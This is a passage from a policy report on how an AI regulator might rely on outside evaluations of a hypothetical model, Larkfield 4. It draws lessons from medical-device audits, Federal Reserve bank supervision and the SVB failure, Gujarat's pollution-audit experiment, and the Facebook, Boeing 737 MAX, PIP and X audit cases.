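South Korea, an affiliate member, has a clearer rule about when to stop relying on these audits. Kang-hyun Kim of its food and drug safety ministry explained that officials can review the MDSAP report instead of auditing the site, but assess Korea-specific requirements separately. If the report contains one fault of the most serious grade, or two of the next grade, officials inspect the site. Manufacturers submitted 54 MDSAP reports or certificates in 2025, and the ministry waived an initial on-site inspection in 40 of those cases. An AI regulator could set similar triggers before it sees any results, which would make it harder for a developer to argue afterwards that a finding was not serious enough to require a full review.

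MDSAP saves work. In a 2024 Japanese survey that Ishibashi presented, 85 per cent of respondents said it had let them reduce on-site audits. But neither the survey nor the number of participating sites shows whether private auditors find as many problems as government inspectors would.

### Accepting a laboratory's result without the full report

MDSAP auditors look at how a company works, while the FDA's Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) covers laboratory tests of the device itself, such as tests for tissue irritation and electrical safety. Congress authorised the scheme as a pilot in 2017 and later made it permanent.

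Under ASCA, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which assess laboratories against an international standard for testing laboratories and the FDA's additional requirements. The FDA then decides whether to admit each laboratory. A manufacturer can have an admitted laboratory test a device by a method the scheme covers, then send the FDA a summary of the tests and a declaration that the device conforms to the relevant standard. FDA reviewers normally accept the results without asking for the full test report.

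ASCA therefore replaces only the detailed checking of certain test reports. The FDA still decides whether the manufacturer chose the right tests for the device and whether all the evidence together justifies letting it on the market. The FDA can also audit the laboratories, suspend or remove them from the program, and ask for more information if it has reason to doubt a result.

The scheme works because the tests follow public standards that leave the laboratory fairly little room for judgment, so a competent laboratory in another country should get much the same result. Few AI evaluations are this repeatable yet. Two skilled teams trying to get dangerous help from a model may use different techniques, and one may succeed where the other fails. An AI regulator could perhaps accept a summary of a standardised test of known attacks, but for open-ended testing it needs to know what the team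 tried.

### What an agency should settle first

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, set out general conditions for schemes like these in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (Recommendation 2012-7, 2012). The recommendation is not legally binding. It covers programmes in which private bodies check whether companies meet regulatory requirements. The companies usually choose and pay these bodies.

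An agency should first compare such a programme with doing the checks itself. Among other things, it should consider whether outside assessment is technically feasible, whether a working market of assessors could develop, and whether the agency has the capacity to supervise them. An agency that wants outside help because it is short of staff may lack that capacity.

If the agency goes ahead, ACUS recommends matching the programme's rigour and independence to the risk. When the risks are high, the agency can use four kinds of rules:

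- accreditation rules that set high standards of competence
- selection rules, such as making assessors disclose conflicts of interest or making companies change assessor after a certain number of assessments
- performance rules that specify how thorough an assessment must be
- reporting rules that give the agency and the public enough information about the process and results

ACUS suggests that agencies may sometimes want assessors to send them results directly. The public should be able to learn about as much about a company's compliance as it could if the agency did the checks itself. Existing standards for assessors may contain confidentiality clauses that prevent such disclosure, so an agency that adopts them may need to add its own reporting rules.

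The agency must also supervise the programme after it starts. It might audit some assessments each year, or buy products from shops and test them. It should have a procedure for handling complaints and make clear that it can remove assessors who break the rules. AI regulators could adapt the shop test cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating part of an evaluator's work on the model the public uses.

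Recommendation 2012-7 assumes that the agency already has requirements an assessor can check a company against. An AI regulator that is unsure whether its requirements are strict enough also needs an adequacy assessment, and accrediting more compliance auditors would not provide one.

### When clean results add up

Suppose the nonprofit that tested Larkfield 4 in November got no useful help with cyberattacks from the model. That shows only that one team failed to misuse it in two weeks, and a criminal group might spend six months trying.

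A regulator may be able to reject a claim that a model is safe after one failed test, but it needs more than one pass to accept the claim. If the team had got the model to produce a serious attack, the regulator would know that Larkfield's safeguards were inadequate, however well the model did on biological weapons.

The rules of auditors and device regulators suggest that an AI regulator should accept a partial outside test in place of its own only if all of these are true:

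- The regulator has its own list of the risks, models and safeguards that matter, so it can see what the test leaves out.
- The evaluator is objective, competent and systematic.
- The report identifies the exact version of the model, the dates, the evaluator's access, the exclusions and anything the evaluator assumed that others would do.
- The regulator has seen the underlying evidence and repeated some of the work.
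- The regulator can ask for more, test the model itself and stop relying on the evaluator.

For the most serious risks, the regulator should do some direct testing even if the outside test meets every condition. An old outside test must also meet the conditions for carrying a finding forward.

Several partial tests can together support a conclusion about the whole, but only if they cover the same version of the model and leave no important gap between them. Someone must also test how the parts work together. For example, one evaluator might find that Larkfield's filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, and another that Larkfield's staff quickly ban anyone the filter reports. But the staff hear only about requests that the filter catches, so a user who gets past the filter also escapes the ban. Neither evaluator would discover this by testing one safeguard alone.

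Small weaknesses can add up too, as errors do in group accounts. A model might give slight help with each of five stages of an attack, and five separate evaluators might each reasonably call the help minor. The regulator needs a stricter limit for each stage or a test of the whole attack. It should also ask whether the evaluators could all have missed the same thing. If they all relied on Larkfield's description of its safeguards, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, by an amount that depends on how likely each test was to miss a real problem.

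For larger risks, reliance still saves time despite this checking, because repeating a sample of tests takes much less work than designing and running all of them. For a minor risk, the checking might use up the time saved, and a regulator could sensibly accept a good report after a short review, as auditors sometimes could with prepaid assets.

A regulator can also combine a recent partial audit with an older full one. When a manufacturer combines its periodic Korean audit with a yearly MDSAP surveillance audit, which may cover only part of the quality system, Korean officials also review the report of the last full-scope MDSAP audit. This works for a factory whose procedures change slowly. Larkfield's regulator has no earlier full review to cover what the partial testing left out, so its decision should state which parts have not been independently tested.

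## How do bank supervisors rely on the work of others?

Unlike Larkfield's regulator, a bank supervisor usually has an earlier full review to build on, because examiners return to the same bank year after year. Each time, they must decide how much of other people's checking to use. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has written rules for this. It supervises the companies that own banks, and some banks directly. Its examiners draw mainly on the work of banks' internal auditors and of other government supervisors.

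### Deciding whether to use a bank's internal audit

Letter SR 13-1, from January 2013, covers institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Under the policy statement attached to it, the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, examiners first judge the internal audit function as a whole and tell the chief auditor whether they consider it effective. They look at:

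- whether the board's audit committee is adequate and independent
- whether the internal auditors are independent, competent and good at their work
- the quality and scope of the audit plan, the methods and the assessment of risks
- the standard of the audit programmes and working papers

The Federal Reserve expects the chief auditor to answer to the audit committee on the audit plan, findings and pay. Someone who joins internal audit from another department should not audit their old work for the first year. Internal auditors should cover high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months, and their papers should explain how they chose each sample. The policy statement does not specify how many of these papers examiners should sample, so examiners use their judgment.

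If examiners consider a bank's internal audit function effective, they can decide whether to use a particular piece of its work. The work must be recent and in an area the examiners already planned to examine. Suppose the internal auditors tested the bank's approval of business loans in March, and examiners plan to test the same thing in June. The examiners could read the auditors' papers from March and then test ten loans instead of sixty, or test none at all. If the bank had been lending heavily to property developers, they might well test all sixty, because examiners must consider extra work in high-risk areas even when internal audit is effective.

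Examiners stop relying on internal audit altogether if they find it ineffective, and they generally find it ineffective if it does not follow the Federal Reserve's guidance. They can overlook smaller faults, such as thin documentation, unless these affect a critical part of the audit function. At least once a year they should check whether anything significant has changed. The arrangement therefore depends on one judgment being up to date. If internal audit gets worse soon after examiners approve it, examiners may cut back their own tests in several areas before anyone notices the decline.

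### Using another supervisor's examination

In many American banking groups, the Federal Reserve supervises the parent company while another federal or state agency supervises the bank. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 16-4, *Relying on the Work of the Regulators* (2016), explains how far its examiners should use the other agency's work when they examine the parent. Since 2021, the letter has applied to most groups with less than $100 billion in assets.

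For simple groups with between $10 billion and $100 billion in assets and satisfactory ratings, examiners should rely heavily on the other agency's work if five conditions are met. The bank must have one of the two best overall ratings on the supervisors' five-point scale, a low or moderate risk profile, stable finances and satisfactory management, and the other agency must have issued its examination report within the past year. Examiners should also understand what the other agency examined and what supports its conclusions.

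A group becomes a candidate for closer supervision if the report is more than a year old, if a rating is less than satisfactory, or if the group's finances are deteriorating in a way the report does not reflect. The last condition would be especially useful in AI because it lets new information override a report that is still formally current. Even when a group meets one of these conditions, the Federal Reserve first tries to fill gaps by talking to the other agency. It considers examining the bank itself only in "rare and limited circumstances".

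This system worked reasonably well when the Federal Reserve's inspector general checked it. The inspector general's *In Accordance With Applicable Guidance, Reserve Banks Rely on the Primary Federal* (2018) found that examiners relied on the other agencies and seemed to be doing so increasingly. But the documents examiners obtained varied, so the inspector general recommended defining what they generally needed to see.

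Supervisors also vary how often they examine banks. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised the size limit for banks it can examine every 18 months, rather than every 12, from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion. According to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), a bank must be well capitalised, with good ratings and no outstanding formal enforcement order, to qualify, and examiners can still come sooner. This is less arbitrary than giving every bank the same interval, provided the ratings are right.

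### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has recently told its examiners to duplicate less work. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), a memo from the heads of its supervision division, set out the new approach in October 2025. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced it in April 2026 and differs in several important details.

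| Question | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When may the Federal Reserve examine a bank in a group if another agency is the bank's main supervisor? | Only if relying on the other agency is "impossible" | Only if relying on it is "not reasonably possible" |
| What could meet that test? | The other agency does not share enough information | The other agency does not give timely access to all its supervisory information |
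| Who checks that a bank has fixed a problem? | Internal audit, if it has a satisfactory rating | Internal audit, if examiners assess its check and find it satisfactory |
| When may examiners repeat the check? | When internal audit has an unsatisfactory rating | When internal audit is ineffective or unsatisfactory, does not exist, or has not checked the fix |
| Who makes sure the fix lasts? | Examiners monitor it after closing the matter | Examiners do not test this, but act again if the fix fails |

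Both memos add that examiners cannot repeat another agency's examination simply because they would have done it differently.

The April memo has better wording on internal audit. Under the October memo, examiners could accept that a problem was fixed if the internal auditors had a good rating, which is close to recognition. The April memo requires examiners to look at the auditors' check of the fix, which is reliance in the proper sense.

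The April memo is riskier when it comes to whether fixes last. Under SR 13-1, internal auditors should test a fix over an appropriate period before closing the matter, but examiners may no longer do the same. If the internal auditors close it too early, examiners may find out only when the problem comes back.

Other American agencies have not gone as far. In August 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a joint rule on when examiners can demand corrections. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices* (2026), still lists validation by examiners among the consequences of a formal demand.

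### Reviews that the bank pays for and the regulator controls

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority or Prudential Regulation Authority can also require a report on a firm by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm.

Either the firm hires a skilled person whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or the regulator appoints one itself. The firm pays in both cases. The regulator decides what the report must cover and receives it. The firm usually sees a draft so that it can correct factual mistakes. Anyone who provides services to the firm must give the skilled person reasonable help.

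This solves much of the problem with audits that a company commissions itself, because the company can't narrow the questions or hide the findings. It does not remove every conflict of interest. A consulting firm that reviews a bank this year may hope to sell it advice next year, and won't want other banks to think it is harsh. The regulator also has to know what to ask, because a careful report on the wrong problem can miss the real one.

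### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

The Federal Reserve supervised SVB directly, together with the state of California, and later published much of its confidential correspondence with the bank. In July 2021 the Federal Reserve (2021) described the risk management of SVB's parent company as satisfactory overall, despite significant weaknesses in some controls. By the end of May 2022 the Federal Reserve (2022) considered governance and risk management below its expectations and had issued an urgent finding about the effectiveness of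 internal audit. In an August review of capital planning at several large banks, the Federal Reserve (2022) found that SVB's internal auditors assessed risks too vaguely to identify them properly. It attributed this to the internal audit problem it had already raised and issued no new finding.

In October 2022, examiners spent four weeks testing SVB's internal audit against SR 13-1. The Federal Reserve (2022) sent SVB its formal conclusions on 27 December, about ten weeks before the bank failed.

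Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of SVB's failure. In the review, published that April, he blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough (Federal Reserve, 2023). SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks (Fox Business, *Fed report on Silicon Valley Bank collapse blames mismanagement, weak government oversight*). Barr also blamed the loosening of rules for midsize banks that followed a 2018 law, and a less assertive style of supervision.

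The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023) also found that supervision of SVB had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity, and that examiners should have looked much harder at the risk from rising interest rates. Examiners did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

### Does SVB show that examiners should duplicate more, or less?

Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks examiners should duplicate less work. In her January 2026 speech, *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, she argued that supervision can drift from the risks that threaten a bank's survival to subjective or tangential issues. She cited SVB as an example, and Starling Trust quotes her as saying that the old approach led examiners and the bank to "overlook or downplay severe interest-rate and liquidity risks".

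This argument has some merit. SVB had received plenty of supervisory warnings, and it failed because of a kind of risk that banking textbooks cover early on. An examiner who spends a month confirming that a bank has fixed its vendor management has a month less to examine its bond portfolio. Supervisors can also use more checking as an excuse for not deciding. The first findings of a review that Bowman commissioned from the consulting firm Starling came out in September 2026. According to The Tribune, Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, but hesitated because they feared acting before they were certain and because it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

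The argument against relying on internal audit is that examiners knew SVB's was weak because they had checked it themselves. A rule that tells examiners to trust internal audit until they find it inadequate works only if they check often enough. The verdict on SVB's risk management went from satisfactory to damning in less than eleven months. The capital review of August 2022 gave examiners a second, separate look at the internal auditors. Both recent memos stop such reviews across several banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits exceed the costs.

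SVB's failure suggests that supervisory judgments can go out of date quickly at a growing bank, and that finding a problem achieves little if nobody makes the bank fix it. It is not good evidence that relying on internal audit brings banks down. Examiners had already found SVB's internal audit deficient, so even the April 2026 rules would probably have let them check the bank's fixes for themselves. The Federal Reserve also did not rely too heavily on another agency, since it was SVB's main federal supervisor.

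The reviews disagree about why supervisors were slow, and none of them is neutral. Federal Reserve staff wrote the 2023 review in under seven weeks, and its preface acknowledged that a longer review could reach different conclusions (Federal Reserve, 2023). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepted the review's criticism of managers and supervisors, but blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises instead of the 2018 reform. Starling also found that the reform did not cause the delays.

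Starling's independence is in doubt too. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that the firm appeared to be deeply connected to Randal Quarles, the architect of the deregulation that Barr's review blamed. They also noted that Bowman had voted for that deregulation. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part in Starling's review. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes Starling's first findings as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Starling worked from much the same record as those reviews, so where it agrees with them, it adds little confirmation.

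All sides agree that supervisors acted too slowly, and the Federal Reserve has made changes in response. Senior officials now get a monthly report on unresolved concerns. In October 2026, Bowman also announced that five regional leaders would each be accountable for all supervision in their region (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure*, 2026).

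### What an AI regulator can borrow

The order of work in SR 13-1 would suit an AI regulator. The regulator could assess a developer's internal checkers first, use their work only in areas where they had done well, and stop relying on them if they were no longer independent or competent. A yearly assessment is probably too infrequent for a company that can reorganise its safety team in a week, so the regulator should also reassess them after any major change in staff or reporting lines.

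Section 166 might be even more useful. Larkfield's regulator lacks a current, independent finding on biological weapons. With a similar power, it could write the questions, approve a team of biologists and send Larkfield the bill, without employing the biologists permanently. A duty on service providers to help would also let the team question the cloud company that runs Larkfield 4. The regulator should name an official who must act on the team's findings by a fixed date, or the findings could go unresolved, like the 31 open warnings.

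Other parts of bank supervision depend on things AI regulators lack. The Federal Reserve assigns each large bank a dedicated team that monitors it continuously and can compare it with similar banks. Some AI developers have begun to admit embedded outside evaluators, but those evaluators cannot order changes. American banks also file quarterly financial reports in a standard format, whereas each AI developer largely decides how to describe its own tests. Internal audit at AI developers is not yet an established profession with written standards, as it is in banking.

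Bank supervisors also have decades of data on loans that went bad and banks that failed, which helps them decide which problems are serious. Guynn and Williams can count a loss as significant harm if it would leave a bank less than "well capitalized". Nobody can yet set a comparable threshold for the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. An AI regulator that copied the Federal Reserve's focus on material risks would have to rely much more on judgment, and a developer could more easily dispute what counted as material.

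The Federal Reserve's new approach to fixes would be a bad model for the most dangerous risks. If a bank's repair to its loan controls fails, examiners can issue another finding, and deposit insurance protects most ordinary customers even if the bank collapses. But the first sign that Larkfield's repair to its biological safeguards had failed might be an attack. The regulator should therefore test such a repair itself, and again after some weeks of real use, before closing the matter.

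## What happened when regulators relied on others' findings?

Silicon Valley Bank is a single case, and people still disagree about why its supervisors were slow. Better evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed the rules of pollution audits for a random half of the factories and measured the results.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

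Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

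Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They listed 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned half of those in each region to new rules. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 233 plants under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules worked like this:

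- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places and came unannounced.
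- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that were under the old rules. Those plants' auditors had not been told to expect rechecks.

### False passes fell by about four-fifths

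Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the rechecks showed that 59 per cent were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

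The new rules made auditors much more honest. These approximate figures, which follow from the study's estimates, cover all the air and water pollutants together:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors' readings for suspended particles were still just below the limit 39 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the rechecks.

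About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, excluding those that were also receiving extra government inspections in a separate experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had high readings on other occasions.

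The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. When inspectors found a plant exceeding the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the factory owner expected the regulator to act on them. An AI developer would likewise have little reason to fear an honest evaluation if a bad result had no consequences.

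### Which part of the reform deserves the credit?

The experiment shows that the package worked as a whole, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got every part. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

Each part probably depended on the others. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money without doing better audits. Rechecks would deter little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

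Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it started, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that their work there might be checked too.

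The study rules out the explanation that the new system attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and those firms reported more pollution under the new rules. Accrediting good evaluators may not solve the problem, since Gujarat had already certified all of these auditors.

Some of the reform would be hard to copy for AI. Pollution has a numerical limit, and a second team can measure what comes out of the same pipe ten days later. Few AI evaluations are that repeatable, so a difference between two teams' results would not show that either team was dishonest. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

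Even so, an AI regulator could fairly easily copy the assignment of evaluators, the central fund and the random rechecks. It would need tests with more repeatable results before it could add the accuracy bonus.

### Facebook's word for it

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. It agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years, and it hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor. As PwC (2018) described the order, the assessor had to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", which left considerable discretion over how much to test. PwC's assessment of the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

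In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of violating the order. The FTC said the company had misrepresented how far users could control their data and what it made available to third parties, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had been assessing that programme. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a new order. Because it settled, the allegations never went to trial.

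The new order suggests what the FTC thought was wrong with the old assessments. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must now collect and test evidence itself and cannot base its conclusions mainly on what Facebook's managers say. The order also forbids Facebook from misleading the assessor. Access to the underlying evidence was the condition that had failed. If an assessor mostly asks managers whether a control works, a regulator who relies on the assessment is relying on the company's opinion of itself.

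The scope of the assessments was also unclear. The FTC apparently had to ask how they covered companies that Facebook had bought. Facebook (2018) explained this in a letter and pointed out that the order limited what the assessor had to evaluate. Regulators should settle such questions before an assessment starts.

The 2019 order made less difference to the assessor's incentives. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, but Facebook still selects one, according to JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*. In terms of the Gujarat comparison, the FTC improved the measurements but still let the company choose who takes them.

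### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

In March 2017 the FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing employees did some of the certification work for the FAA, under a programme that Congress had mandated. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

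Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful partway through development but did not properly inform the FAA's certification engineers. It also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, so the software received less attention, according to Good Morning America's report on the congressional investigation.

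Boeing concealed a simulator test from the FAA, according to ASIS International's summary of the committee's final report. In the test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Two conditions for reliance had failed. The FAA did not know about a material change, and it could not see important evidence. The episode also shows that a regulator can delegate routine work and keep the dangerous parts for itself only if the regulator decides which parts are dangerous. If Larkfield could label a new safeguard as minor, it would effectively decide what the regulator examined.

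AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that one of the congressional investigators asked how an aircraft could be demonstrably unsafe and still comply with FAA regulations. Part of the answer is that an aircraft can meet requirements that are themselves inadequate. Some of the assumptions behind the requirements were wrong, including the one about how fast pilots react, so the FAA might still have approved a dangerous aircraft even if it had repeated Boeing's compliance checks perfectly.

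The committee's Democratic staff wrote the final report, which blamed both Boeing and the FAA, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. A report written by one party's staff warrants some caution, but AirlineGeeks found its conclusions largely in line with what federal investigators had collected. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

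### The certifier that did not have to look

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe. EU law required manufacturers of such implants to have a private certifier, called a notified body, audit their quality systems, and PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

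Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent by then. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the certifier's duties in February 2017. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, such as working out whether the manufacturer could keep its certificate.

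The ruling makes sense as a reading of the law, but it leaves a gap in patients' protection. A certifier that never examines the implants or the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to examine them. A dishonest manufacturer that knows the date of every visit can also have the right silicone in stock that day.

PIP's certificate failed the condition that the finding must concern the same object, because TÜV Rheinland had certified a system for making implants from approved silicone and PIP was selling implants made from unapproved silicone. Anyone relying on the certificate also needed to know what the certifier had examined. Many patients and surgeons probably assumed that someone had tested the actual implants.

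The court also held that certifiers exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the ruling, reports that a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had decided a PIP case by then had found the certifier not liable. Because the threat of lawsuits varies this much between countries, a regulator should not count on it to keep certifiers careful.

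The EU changed the rules two months after the judgment. Its new Medical Device Regulation requires certifiers to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. That is still infrequent, but manufacturers no longer know when to prepare for an audit.

### An audit that the European Commission did not accept

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent compliance audit every year. The European Commission, which supervises them, can use the audits, but it also checks for itself and does not have to accept their conclusions.

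X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit, which covered, among other things, the public archive of advertisements that Article 39 of the Act requires. FTI's report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), concluded that X had compiled the archive and made it available as required, and that the archive contained the required information. FTI also suggested making the archive easier to search.

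The Commission reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X had breached Article 39, for these reasons among others:

- Users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time.
- The archive gave a link to each advertisement instead of its content.
- X made users wait 200 seconds for a report. Commission staff bypassed the delay and got accurate reports in 15 seconds.
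- A researcher looked for 250 randomly chosen advertisements that X had shown to French users, and found only 58 per cent of them.
- The programming interface, which should let researchers collect the data automatically, did not work in the Commission's tests. X said it had fixed a bug in July 2024, but the interface still failed in February 2025.

X cited FTI's favourable conclusion in its defence. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value". It also noticed that the body of FTI's report undermined the conclusion by describing problems that the summary left out. FTI's staff could not get the programming interface to work, and they wrote that the search results were too challenging for the average user.

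Part of the disagreement was about law, such as whether a link counts as content, and X disputed the Commission's reading. An auditor can reasonably misread a new legal requirement. But the missing advertisements and the broken interface were factual matters the Commission could test.

FTI's overall opinion of X was negative, and it warned that X lacked adequate controls against deceptive design. The Commission later found that X's paid "verified" badge deceived users, one of the three breaches for which it fined X €120 million (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission needed its own evidence to tell that the audit gave a useful warning about deceptive design but was misleading on another subject.

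X replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO for the following year. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that FTI had been the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed its wider risks to society. BDO followed guidance from an industry group and gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The guidance's rationale is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being held liable if the Commission later contradicts them.

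Changing auditors can protect independence, and some EU rules for other audits require it. But when the audited company chooses the new auditor, it can pick one it expects to be less critical. Withholding conclusions also leaves the regulator with the least help on the duties it is most worried about.

### Do people notice only the failures?

The Facebook, Boeing and PIP cases show how reliance can fail, but not how often it does. Looking only at disasters can make reliance seem foolish. Manufacturers' employees have certified a great many aircraft correctly, and Congress does not hold inquiries into those.

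This objection is much weaker against the Gujarat study. Duflo and colleagues included every eligible plant they could identify in two regions, rather than picking plants where something had gone wrong, so the 29-point gap is a fair estimate of how badly that system was working. Other audit systems are not necessarily as bad. Financial auditors, for example, may have more to lose from a ruined reputation.

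Shared inspections of medicine factories are the best-documented case that may count as a success. Under an agreement between the United States and the EU, each side can use the other's inspections instead of sending its own staff. From 2014, FDA experts travelled to Europe to observe audits of all 28 national inspectorates. The FDA also checked each country's rules on conflicts of interest and arranged to receive confidential inspection reports. It finished this work for the most common inspections in July 2019. The EU had assessed the FDA before the arrangement took effect in November 2017, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

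*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reported that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing information from its European partners. According to an FDA report quoted in the trade article *MRA*, this reliance cut routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25 per cent in 2019. Regulators appear to have used some of the time saved for inspections in Asia. Pink Sheet's *Inspection Data Reveals US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement's Impact On China and India* found that inspections were already shifting there before the agreement took full effect.

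The agreement is called "mutual recognition", but it is closer to reliance, because FDA staff review the other side's findings before deferring an inspection. It excludes some products, such as human blood and tissue, and either side can still inspect for itself in specific circumstances, according to *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?*. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States. GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that the change followed a successful pilot and that the authorities decide case by case whether to rely on them.

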